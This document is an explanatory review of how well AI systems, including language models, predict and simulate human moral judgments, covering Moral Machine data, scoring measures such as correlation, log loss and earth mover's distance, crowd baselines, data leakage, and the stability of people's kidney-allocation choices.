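# How well AI systems predict and simulate human moral judgment, and what would count as success

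## What is being predicted, and from what data?

A moral judgment is someone's verdict that an act, person or choice is right, wrong, better or worse. Psychologists have long collected such verdicts by describing cases to people and recording their answers. Over the past decade, computer scientists have also used these records, called moral elicitation data, to build AI systems meant to give the same answers. Some researchers want a cheap stand-in for human participants in experiments. Others want machines to choose as the public would when lives are at stake, as with self-driving cars or programs that match donated kidneys to patients.

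A participant in such a study reads a scenario, or short description of a case, and usually answers in one of two formats. On a rating scale, the participant gives the case a number. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States rate thirty cases from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In one case, a person whipped his pony because it had broken loose from its pen. The ratings averaged −1.96 with a standard deviation of 2.04 (a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their average), so many ratings were far from the average. In a pairwise comparison, the participant sees two options and picks the one that should be chosen. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people to choose which of two patients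 should get a single available kidney.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of pairwise moral comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016. It adapts the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether it is permissible to sacrifice a bystander to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. The website replaces the trolley with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or it can swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors saw pictures of the two outcomes, could ask for a written description, and clicked on the outcome they preferred.

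Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) calls this the largest public dataset on human moral judgment at that time.

Each session had thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered six factors, with two dilemmas for each: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, number, and species (human or pet). The software also randomised three other factors: whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal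 and a cat.

This design allows about 26 million different dilemmas, so researchers can separate the influence of one factor from the others. With so many dilemmas, however, hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so the data cannot directly show whether a visitor would have given the same answer again.

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect, which is a difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else that varied. For age it is

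$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly}) = 0.49$$

Since one side or the other always dies, a gap of 0.49 means that the young survived in roughly three out of four such choices. The strongest of the nine preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

These preferences come from whoever found the viral site and chose to play, so they can't be read as the preferences of humanity. Among the users who gave their details, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, while only 130 countries reached a hundred, so a worldwide average is weighted heavily towards the countries with the most players. This weighting matters because preferences vary between countries. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was much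 weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in the Western or Latin American clusters.

Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the census on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians. But reweighting can only correct for measured traits, and the census does not record people's interest in driverless-car puzzles.

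The answer format is a separate problem that a larger sample would not fix. Moral Machine visitors had to choose which of two groups to kill. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some British and American participants a similar forced choice and offered others a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those offered the third option took it.

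Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not the third. When Bigman and Gray changed that wording in a follow-up study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The MIT group also had slider settings from 585,531 of its users, who could place each factor at a neutral midpoint. These users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, but on social status they tended to choose equality, contrary to their earlier forced choices. The sliders started at positions inferred from those choices, which may have pulled the settings towards them. A model could therefore predict forced choices perfectly and still wrongly predict the same people's answers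 to a different question on the same subject.

### Two kinds of system

A choice model is a statistical model that turns features of the options into a probability that a person picks each one. The modeller first writes each outcome as a list of numbers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which draws on 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons, uses 22 features per outcome: passengers or pedestrians, the legality of the crossing, and a count for each of the twenty character types. Fitting the model means finding a weight for every feature so that the weighted sums best reproduce the recorded choices. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two lists and $w$ is the list of weights, a common form is

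$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_A - x_B)}}$$

Two outcomes with equal scores get 50% each, and an outcome that scores one point higher than its rival gets 73%. A car acting on such a model would not need these probabilities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes a car that would compute the weighted sum for each option and choose the option with the highest. Much of the appeal of such a model is that anyone can inspect its weights, but a consideration the modeller left out cannot affect the prediction, however much it matters to people.

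Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on a vast body of writing to assign probabilities to the next word. A researcher can then give it the scenario in ordinary sentences. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) encodes the same Moral Machine dilemmas both as 26 numbers and as a written description of a car with failed brakes. The prompt typically contains the scenario and the question. Sometimes it also describes the person whose answer the researcher wants, which is called persona prompting. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) applies this technique to car dilemmas and uses demographic records from 463,675 Moral Machine users for the human side of the comparison.

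One run of a language model gives one answer, so researchers need other methods to predict the spread of answers in a population. One is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and treating the answers as if they came from different people. Another is to ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for proportions and standard deviations recovers the range of human responses better than common strategies do. Researchers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Centaur, for instance, is a model from the Llama family fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

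### Three targets and three tests

Suppose a hundred people rate a case from −4 to +4, and fifty answer +3 while the other fifty answer −3. A system could aim to predict the average judgment, the distribution of judgments, or one person's judgment. If it outputs 0, it gets the average exactly right but matches nobody's answer and doesn't show that people are split. If it predicts fifty answers of +3 and fifty of −3, it gets the distribution right too, but it may not be able to predict who gives which answer. Assigning answers to people by coin flip would get about half of them wrong, by six points each. A system that predicts one participant's judgment perfectly may be useless for predicting the other ninety-nine.

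A system that predicted every person correctly would also get the spread and the average right. Real predictors make mistakes, and those mistakes may not cancel out. If 60% of people would swerve in some dilemma, the best guess about any stranger is "swerve", but adding up those guesses gives a forecast that 100% of people would swerve.

The difference between targets also appears in test results. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined twenty datasets, including the Moral Machine, and scored 45 language models on how closely their predicted share of people giving each answer matched the actual share. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions that divide people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result gives no reason to expect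 that progress on consensus questions will bring progress on divided ones.

Individuals are harder still to predict, at least from demographics alone. Awad and colleagues analysed survey answers from 492,921 Moral Machine users and found that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had no sizable effect on any of the nine preferences. Estimates of the average therefore depend less on who took part, but these traits give little help in predicting how one person's judgments will differ from another's.

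Whatever the target, a fair test must use answers that nobody used to build the system (out-of-sample data). Researchers can hold back answers in three ways, and each tests something different.

- **New answers from a known person.** The system learns from ten of a visitor's thirteen choices and predicts the other three.
- **A new person.** The system has seen none of this held-out participant's answers. It has to rely on what people in general choose, plus whatever description of the person is available.
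- **A new kind of scenario.** The case raises considerations that the training cases did not.

One visitor's personal weights might predict that visitor's remaining choices well but be of little use for predicting a stranger's. A system that predicts the majority answer for everyone applies readily to strangers, but it misses how a known person differs from the majority. Either approach could fail when moved from questions about cars to questions about kidneys.

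The third test is easy to confuse with a weaker one, which only requires a new combination of familiar features. Almost every Moral Machine dilemma is new to the system in this weaker sense, because it recombines the same twenty characters and nine factors. A dilemma would be new in the stronger sense if the car were only 70% sure that the shape ahead is a child, since the website presented every character and every death as certain, or if one of the pedestrians were the respondent's husband. The 22-feature model has no input for either uncertainty or relationships. A language model can accept both as text, but it is hard to tell whether a case is new to it, since published scenarios may be in its training data. Schröder and colleagues suspect this of the scenarios behind some well-known reports of close agreement.

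### Predicting an answer and simulating a respondent

A system can predict the answer to a case without simulating the people who gave it. To simulate them, it must also change its answers when the case changes, in the same direction as people do and by roughly the same amount. Schröder and colleagues tested this by altering a few words in each of their scenarios. People gave an average rating of −2.36 to someone who closed an elevator door before an elderly neighbour could get in. When an elderly mosquito replaced the neighbour, the average rose to +1.22. The ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose only from −3.47 to −3.28. Later models may well handle this change better. But testing only the original wording would not have revealed the problem, because the model and the participants both disapproved in that case.

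A prediction can also cover how a person's judgments relate to one another. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five language models with people who had judged a physician's response to fraudulent billing at work. Both the people and the models rated the physician's character higher when the physician reported the fraud than when the physician stayed silent. Reporting barely changed people's ratings of the physician's wish to help others (−0.01 on a six-point scale), but it raised every model's ratings of that motive, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. The models might be adequate for a researcher who needed only the verdict on character, but they would mislead one studying how people see whistleblowers. Wu and Dreher treat forecasting an average effect, reproducing an individual and representing the relations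 among judgments as "different validation problems".

Even a perfect simulation of people's moral judgments would not show that the judgments are correct. The Moral Machine data record which outcome participants preferred, but *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) observes that researchers have used such dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm makes the "right" decision. A critique co-written by the philosopher Scott Hill calls the project seriously misguided, partly because participants never saw the variants of the trolley problem that bear on how to program a car. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, but Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred to spare the young. A system that picks a child over a pensioner would match those visitors' preference and break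 the German rule.

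## Which scores show that a prediction is good?

Researchers score a moral simulator by comparing its predictions with human answers. The same predictions can look nearly perfect on one score and worse than guessing on another. A score that suits predictions of the average judgment may not show how well the simulator predicts the spread of opinion or any individual's judgment.

### Ratings: correlation and squared error

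Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If $h_i$ is the average human rating of scenario $i$, $m_i$ is the model's rating of it, and a bar marks an average over all scenarios, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Shifting or stretching either list doesn't change $r$. *Machine individuality* (2026) relies on this property to compare human and model ratings that use different scales. But it also means that $r$ doesn't show whether a model's ratings are all a point too high or all twice as extreme as they should be.

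Mean squared error (MSE) does detect such faults, because it measures the gap between each prediction and its target:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i-h_i)^2$$

The following table compares two models on six scenarios, rated from −4 to +4. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario (invented) | Human average | Extreme model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a partner's diary | −2.4 | −3.9 | −1.9 |
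| Jumps a queue | −1.6 | −2.7 | −2.1 |
| Forgets a friend's birthday | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Returns a lost umbrella | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Gives up a seat on the bus | +1.6 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| Donates blood | +2.4 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| **Correlation with humans** | | 0.9995 | 0.95 |
| **Mean squared error** | | 1.13 | 0.29 |

Every rating from the extreme model is too far from zero, by as much as 1.5 points, yet its correlation is almost perfect. The uneven model puts two pairs of scenarios in the wrong order, but its squared error is about a quarter as large as the extreme model's. The extreme model is therefore better for ranking acts from worst to best, and the uneven one is better for estimating how bad people think an act is. The ranking of real models can also depend on the score used. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, GPT-5 had the highest correlation of four models, but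 Qwen-3-32B had the lowest squared error.

One argument for correlation is that the extreme model's ratings are easy to correct. Multiplying them by 0.62 brings all six within a tenth of a point of the human averages. A researcher with human ratings for some scenarios could estimate that factor and check it on the others. Without any human ratings, nobody would know that the model's ratings needed correcting.

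Some faults remain after rescaling. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison, led by Matthew Grizzard, of two OpenAI models with 940 people on sixty situations. The correlations were high, but one model used only nine different scores and the other sixteen, while the human averages took 57 different values. Rescaling cannot separate two situations to which a model gave the same score.

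Mean squared error (MSE) does not show whether predictions are consistently too high or low, too spread out or compressed, or in the wrong order. It can also be small simply because the targets lie close together. If the scenario averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, a model that answers every question with the overall average has an MSE of only 0.25, even though it does not distinguish between the scenarios.

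### Choices: accuracy, log loss and calibration

For pairwise comparisons, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of choices predicted correctly. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when most participants choose the same way. If 80% of participants would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, a program that always answers "the younger" is 80% accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list the use of accuracy on such lopsided data among the errors that undermine scientific claims about machine learning.

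Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction was. Log loss takes this into account. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that a participant picks option A in question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the participant picked A and 0 if the participant picked B. Then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

A lower log loss is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.69 whichever option the participant picks. A forecast of 99% scores 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong.

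Suppose two models each predict eight choices out of ten correctly. One gives 99% to its favoured option every time, and the other gives 80%. They are equally accurate, but their log losses are 0.93 and 0.50. The confident model scores worse than one that gives 50% every time, because its two mistakes add so much to its loss. This heavy penalty is also the weakness of log loss, since a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes the score infinite. Researchers therefore usually keep forecasts slightly away from 0% and 100%.

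Calibration asks whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Among all the choices to which a model gives 70%, about 70% should occur. To measure this, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability and calculates

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\,\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$. The 99% model is off by 19 points and the 80% model is perfectly calibrated. But good calibration is cheap. If 60% of people would swerve in some dilemma, forecasting "60% likely to swerve" for every person is perfectly calibrated and gives no clue as to who will do it. Log loss is the better single score because it worsens both when the probabilities are off and when they fail to separate one case from another.

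A moral question may have no correct choice to score predictions against. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models with people on kidney allocation and includes indecision as a possible answer. It concludes that accuracy against the majority choice cannot be the only measure when people are uncertain.

### Spread of opinion: two distances

To score a predicted distribution, researchers measure how far it is from the distribution of human answers. Let $p_k$ be the share of people who give answer $k$ and $q_k$ the predicted share. The total variation distance is

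$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It takes no account of how far apart the answers are on the scale. The earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) does. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, with work equal to the amount of earth times the distance moved. On a scale with equal steps of one point it is

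$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_k |P_k-Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of answers at or below point $k$.

Suppose half of a group answers +3 and the other half −3. One forecast puts half the group at +2 and half at −2, and a second puts everybody at 0. The total variation distance is 1 for both, the worst possible value, because neither forecast puts anyone at +3 or −3. The earth mover's distance is 1 for the first forecast and 3 for the second, so the first, which predicted the split, correctly gets the better score.

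Earth mover's distance can give a better score to a forecast that misses a disagreement than to one that predicts it. If half the group answers +1 and half −1, a forecast that everyone will answer 0 has a distance of 1, while a forecast that half will answer +3 and half −3 has a distance of 2. The measure also counts a shift from +2 to +4 the same as a shift from −1 to +1, though only the second changes an answer from "wrong" to "right".

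*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition in predicting disagreement among annotators, uses the earth mover's distance for answers on an ordered scale and the Manhattan distance for answers without an order. The Manhattan distance is twice the total variation distance.

A raw distance is hard to read without something to compare it with. In SimBench, the benchmark that includes the Moral Machine, Hu and colleagues compare each model with a uniform forecast $u$, which gives every answer an equal share:

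$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{TV}(p,q)}{\text{TV}(p,u)}\right)$$

A perfect forecast scores 100 and the uniform forecast scores 0. If people split 80–20 and a model predicts 70–30, it scores 67. The formula becomes erratic when people are almost evenly divided. For a 52–48 split, a forecast of 55–45 is only three points off but scores −50, because the uniform forecast of 50–50 is only two points off. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance over a whole dataset instead. Ten of their 45 models still scored below zero. But beating the uniform forecast is a weak test, since that forecast uses no human answers.

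### The crowd baseline

Neither distance depends on which person gave which answer. Comparing each prediction with the right person's answer isn't enough to score predictions about individuals, as an example with invented numbers shows.

People rate many scenarios from −4 to +4. The scenario averages have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the ratings within any one scenario have a standard deviation of 1.35. The corresponding variances are $2.5^2 = 6.25$ and $1.35^2 \approx 1.82$. A crowd baseline gives every person the average answer to each scenario. It accounts for all the variance between scenarios and none of the variance between people, and its correlation with the individual ratings is the square root of the share it accounts for:

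$$r = \sqrt{\frac{6.25}{6.25+1.82}} \approx 0.88$$

A researcher could report that a system predicts individual moral judgments with a correlation of 0.88 when the system cannot tell any two people apart. Now replace the scenarios with a set whose averages vary by only 0.5, leaving the disagreement between people as it was:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{0.25+1.82}} \approx 0.35$$

Only the choice of scenarios has changed. The baseline contains as much information about people as before, and its squared error is 1.82 in both cases.

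*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) applies the same rule to the time people took over content-moderation decisions. The experiment varied certain features of the posts, and these features explained 6.6% of the variance in decision times. A predictor that captured all their effects would therefore correlate with the times of single decisions at about 0.26, the square root of 0.066.

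Averaging the human answers also raises a correlation. If thirty people rate each scenario, the variance of 1.82 shrinks to about 0.06 in their average. The same predictor then correlates at more than 0.99 with the group averages in the wide set of scenarios, and at 0.90 in the narrow one. So a correlation with averages can't be compared with a correlation with individuals, even on the same scale and the same cases. A widely cited correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5 and human moral ratings is high partly because it compares averages, and partly because its 464 scenarios, as Schröder and colleagues note, range from yelling at a server to harming another person.

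Individual prediction should therefore be measured as a gain over the crowd baseline:

$$\text{gain} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{crowd}}}$$

Suppose a better system uses facts about each person to cut the squared error from 1.82 to 1.50. This is an 18% reduction on either set of scenarios, but the correlation rises from 0.88 to 0.90 on the wide set and from 0.35 to 0.52 on the narrow set. Judged by correlation, the same individual information looks negligible in one study and impressive in the other. For choices, the equivalent of the reduction in squared error is the gain in accuracy over always predicting the majority's option, or the improvement in log loss over predicting the crowd's percentages for everyone.

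Few studies compare a language model's predictions with the crowd baseline. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human respondents. Six of them compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none reported how well the crowd baseline would have done. Ahn and colleagues then compared a language model with the baseline on four public datasets of surveys and social-science experiments, which cover many topics besides morality. The baseline beat the language model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100.

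They also calculated a score that removes the crowd's contribution altogether. From each human answer and each prediction, they subtracted the average human answer to that question. They then took the squared correlation between what was left, which they call de-meaned $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{dm}} = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\; \hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\right)$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ is the prediction and $\bar z_i$ is the average human answer. Predicting the average human answer gets no credit on this score. The language models scored between 1.8% and 10.8%. Since this score is still a correlation, it also ignores scale, so predicted deviations that are all half the right size would get a perfect score.

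Omitting the crowd baseline can change what a study appears to show. One team found that its simulated respondents predicted people's answers nearly as well as those people's own earlier answers did. Another team used the same simulations to predict new answers and found that they barely told participants apart. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first team's test, the simulation reached 89.0% of the accuracy of people's earlier answers, while the crowd baseline reached 92.6%. Predictions close to the average answer score well on this test, even if they reflect nothing about the person.

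A fair objection to the crowd baseline is that it uses other people's answers to the same question, which a language model usually doesn't have. One group of researchers left it out of their own comparison for this reason. The objection matters when the goal is to predict the average answer to a new scenario, which no crowd has answered yet. It matters less when the claim is about a particular person, because the system is then supposed to add something to what is true of people in general. To avoid penalizing one dataset's language model for getting the averages wrong, Ahn and colleagues also tried subtracting the model's own average prediction for each question instead of the human average. Its de-meaned $R^2$ rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

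### What to hold back, and how answers leak

All of these scores mean little if the system already had access to the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. That relationship will be absent from the cases the claim is about, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. In their survey, they found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, correcting the errors eliminated the reported advantage of complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old method.

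The most common way to make a test set is to hold back a random share of the answers. Suppose a hundred people each rate forty scenarios, and a researcher holds back 800 of the 4,000 ratings at random. The training data will still contain about 32 ratings from each person and 80 of each scenario, so the test shows only whether the model can fill gaps in a nearly complete survey, and other claims need a different split.

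| What the researcher holds back | What the model can still learn from | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | The same people and the same scenarios | Filling gaps in a survey |
| Every rating by twenty people | Other people's ratings of the same scenarios | Predicting strangers on familiar scenarios |
| Every rating of eight scenarios | The same people's ratings of other scenarios | Predicting known people on new scenarios |
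| A whole study | Studies with other people, scenarios and questions | Predicting the results of new research |

To test predictions about strangers' judgments of new scenarios, the researcher must keep both the twenty people and the eight scenarios out of the training data. Reworded versions of a scenario must also stay together, either all in the training data or all in the test data, or the model will be trained on near copies of test cases. Keeping related items together is called block cross-validation. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a medical study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but images from the same patients appeared in both its training data and its test data.

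One of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, a collection of 210 social-science experiments, shows how much the split can matter. Its creators had fine-tuned a language model on 170 of the experiments and held back the other 40. One version of the model had a de-meaned $R^2$ of 7.57% on the training experiments and 0.73% on the held-back ones. The held-back experiments do not seem to have been harder, since GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50% on the training experiments and 1.77% on the held-back ones. A test on the training experiments alone would have suggested that the fine-tuned model was five times as good as GPT-4o-mini.

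Even a crowd baseline looks too accurate if the average used to predict a person's rating includes that rating. In the invented example, with five people rating a scenario, the expected squared error is 1.46 with the person's own rating included and 2.28 with only the other four ratings. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by splitting the participants into five groups and predicting each group's ratings from the averages of the other four groups.

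Leakage is harder to rule out with a language model, because researchers often cannot inspect its training data. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. They collected 22,451 posts from after the GPT models' training cut-off, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's telltale phrases, and then asked it three times whether each rewritten post came from the forum. They kept only the 1,618 posts (7.2%) that it never identified. This lowers the risk that the models are repeating memorised verdicts, but people judged the original posts while the models judged the rewritten ones, so some of the measured disagreement may come from details lost in the rewriting.

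*The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, which concerns predictions from brain scans, recommends two further safeguards. Researchers can keep some data in a "lockbox" until the final evaluation, or test the finished model on a different dataset. For moral judgment, newly written scenarios and newly recruited participants would provide both safeguards.

### Why contested cases are more informative

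Suppose 95% of people condemn an act. A crowd baseline that predicts the majority view for everyone is correct for 95% of them, so even a perfect predictor of individuals could improve on it by only five percentage points. If 55% condemn the act, the possible improvement is 45 points. Predicting the crowd's percentages for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, which is almost as bad as giving each answer a 50% chance. A test made mostly of cases where nearly everyone agrees therefore cannot distinguish a system that predicts individuals from one that repeats the majority view.

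A model can also score well on easy cases without predicting how opinion is divided. A model that predicts unanimous condemnation is off by five percentage points when 95% of people condemn an act, and by 45 when 55% do. Russo and colleagues found that the models they tested matched the human split closely when people largely agreed, but less closely as disagreement grew.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism prediction that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated how well the method would work on the general population. Researchers would make the same mistake if they left out hard moral cases, tested a system only on theft, cruelty and rescue, and then claimed that it predicts moral judgment in general.

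A test made only of contested cases would mislead in the other direction, because their average ratings tend to cluster near the middle of the scale, which lowers correlations just as the narrow set of scenarios did. Including both contested and uncontested cases, and reporting the scores separately for each level of agreement, is more informative.

People can also give different answers without holding different moral views. Some may have misunderstood the scenario, which is why *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* had people rate how clear each one was. A 55–45 split could come from two groups with firm views, in which case a good enough system could predict who belongs to which, or from people who would answer differently if asked again next week. In the second case, the noise ceiling (the best score any predictor could reach given how inconsistent the answers are) may be barely higher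 than the crowd baseline.

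## How consistent are people's own moral judgments?

To find out whether a 55–45 split comes from firm views or from wavering, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once. If a person's answers vary for reasons that no predictor could know about, even a perfect predictor will sometimes be wrong. Response stability measures how much they vary:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their most frequent answer}}{\text{times the person answered the question}}$$

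With two options, stability ranges from 50% to 100%. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The best forecast of that person's next answer is A, and it will be wrong about one time in five. The average stability of a group is therefore an estimate of the noise ceiling for predictions of individual answers.

### The same patients for two weeks

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients who needed the only available kidney, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people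 in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

Study One described each patient by life expectancy gained, child dependents, drinking and serious crimes. Stability was about 99% on the three cases meant to be easy. Two of the three cases meant to be hard were not, since participants made the same choice 92% of the time. On the one contested case, which split participants 59–41, stability was 89.7%.

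Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. People disagreed on all three of its hard cases. The table below lists the more popular patient's years of life gained first.

| Repeated choice in Study Two | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial cases | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% | about 0 |
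| 25 years gained against 20 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 22.6 points |
| 10 years gained against 20 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 33.5 points |
| 5 years gained against 10 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 16.0 points |

A close split can hide fairly firm individual leanings, as the 52.9% case shows. If every participant had chosen the more popular patient with 53% probability each time, average stability over twenty repeats would have been about 59%. Actual stability was 86%, so most people had a preference that lasted for the two weeks, but they disagreed about which patient to prefer. Individuals' stability on the hard cases ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six.

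### Between 63% and 86%

In the 63.2% case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and has two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and has one dependent, but has waited seven years rather than five and could work thirty hours a week rather than ten. A crowd baseline that always predicts A is right 63.2% of the time, and a predictor that always gave each participant's usual choice would be right 85.8% of the time. A system that claims to predict individuals should therefore be judged on where it falls between about 63% and 86%. An accuracy of 80% would cover about three-quarters of that range, while 95% would be a reason to suspect leakage.

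The ceiling depends on what information the predictor has. A system given the two patients but nothing about the participant can't do better than 63.2%, because it has to predict the same answer for everyone. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* uses a ceiling of this kind, estimated from how often different people see different emotions in the same face. A system that was also given a participant's mood that day might exceed 86%, if mood was what changed the answers.

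A person's own earlier answer might seem to be the best possible predictor of the next one, but it falls well short of the ceiling, because the earlier answer may itself have been a departure from the usual one. Take someone with a stability of 0.86 whose departures are independent of one another. Two of this person's answers match if both are the usual choice or both are departures:

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

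So one earlier answer matches the next about 76% of the time. Taking the majority of three earlier answers raises this to 82%, and more repeats bring it closer to 86%. (The participants in Study Two differed in stability, which raises the average rate for a single earlier answer to nearly 80%, since matches between two answers are especially common among people who hardly ever waver.)

This matters for a popular way of reporting results, which divides a system's accuracy by the person's own consistency on a retest. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes one project that measured simulated versions of 1,052 Americans against retest consistency. On this scale, a perfect predictor of the person in the example would score 0.86/0.76, or 113%. A score of 100% would mean only that the system had done as well as a single earlier answer. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical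 Descriptions* (2026) similarly estimates two ceilings for ratings, one for a typical human rater and one for an ideal model with no noise of its own.

The 86% is probably a little too high. Stability is the share of repeats on which a person gave their more frequent answer, so chance variation tends to raise it. Someone who answers by flipping a fair coin has a true stability of 50%, but their expected score is 75% after two repeats, 62% after ten and 59% after twenty. The bias is modest in Study One, which had up to ten repeats, and Study Two, which had up to twenty, and it is negligible for people with a strong leaning. It would be serious in a survey that asks each question only twice.

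Researchers can avoid the bias by predicting each answer from the same person's other answers. This correctly gives 50% on average for the coin flipper, but it can set the ceiling too low when there are few other answers to learn from. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on methods for comparing models with brain data, therefore recommends calculating both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate and treating the ceiling as lying between them.

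### Why answers change

Carelessness does not seem to explain much of the instability. In Study Two, participants could go back and change each choice when a confirmation window appeared, but they did so less than 2% of the time on any repeated case. Slower answers were not more consistent either. Average stability across all six cases was 93.1% for all answers and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. On the hard cases, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the 52.9% case, these departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choices.

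Having patients who differ in many ways is also not enough to make judgments unstable. In one of the easy cases in Study Two, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the hard cases, yet stability was 99.0%. Four of the five differences favoured the same patient.

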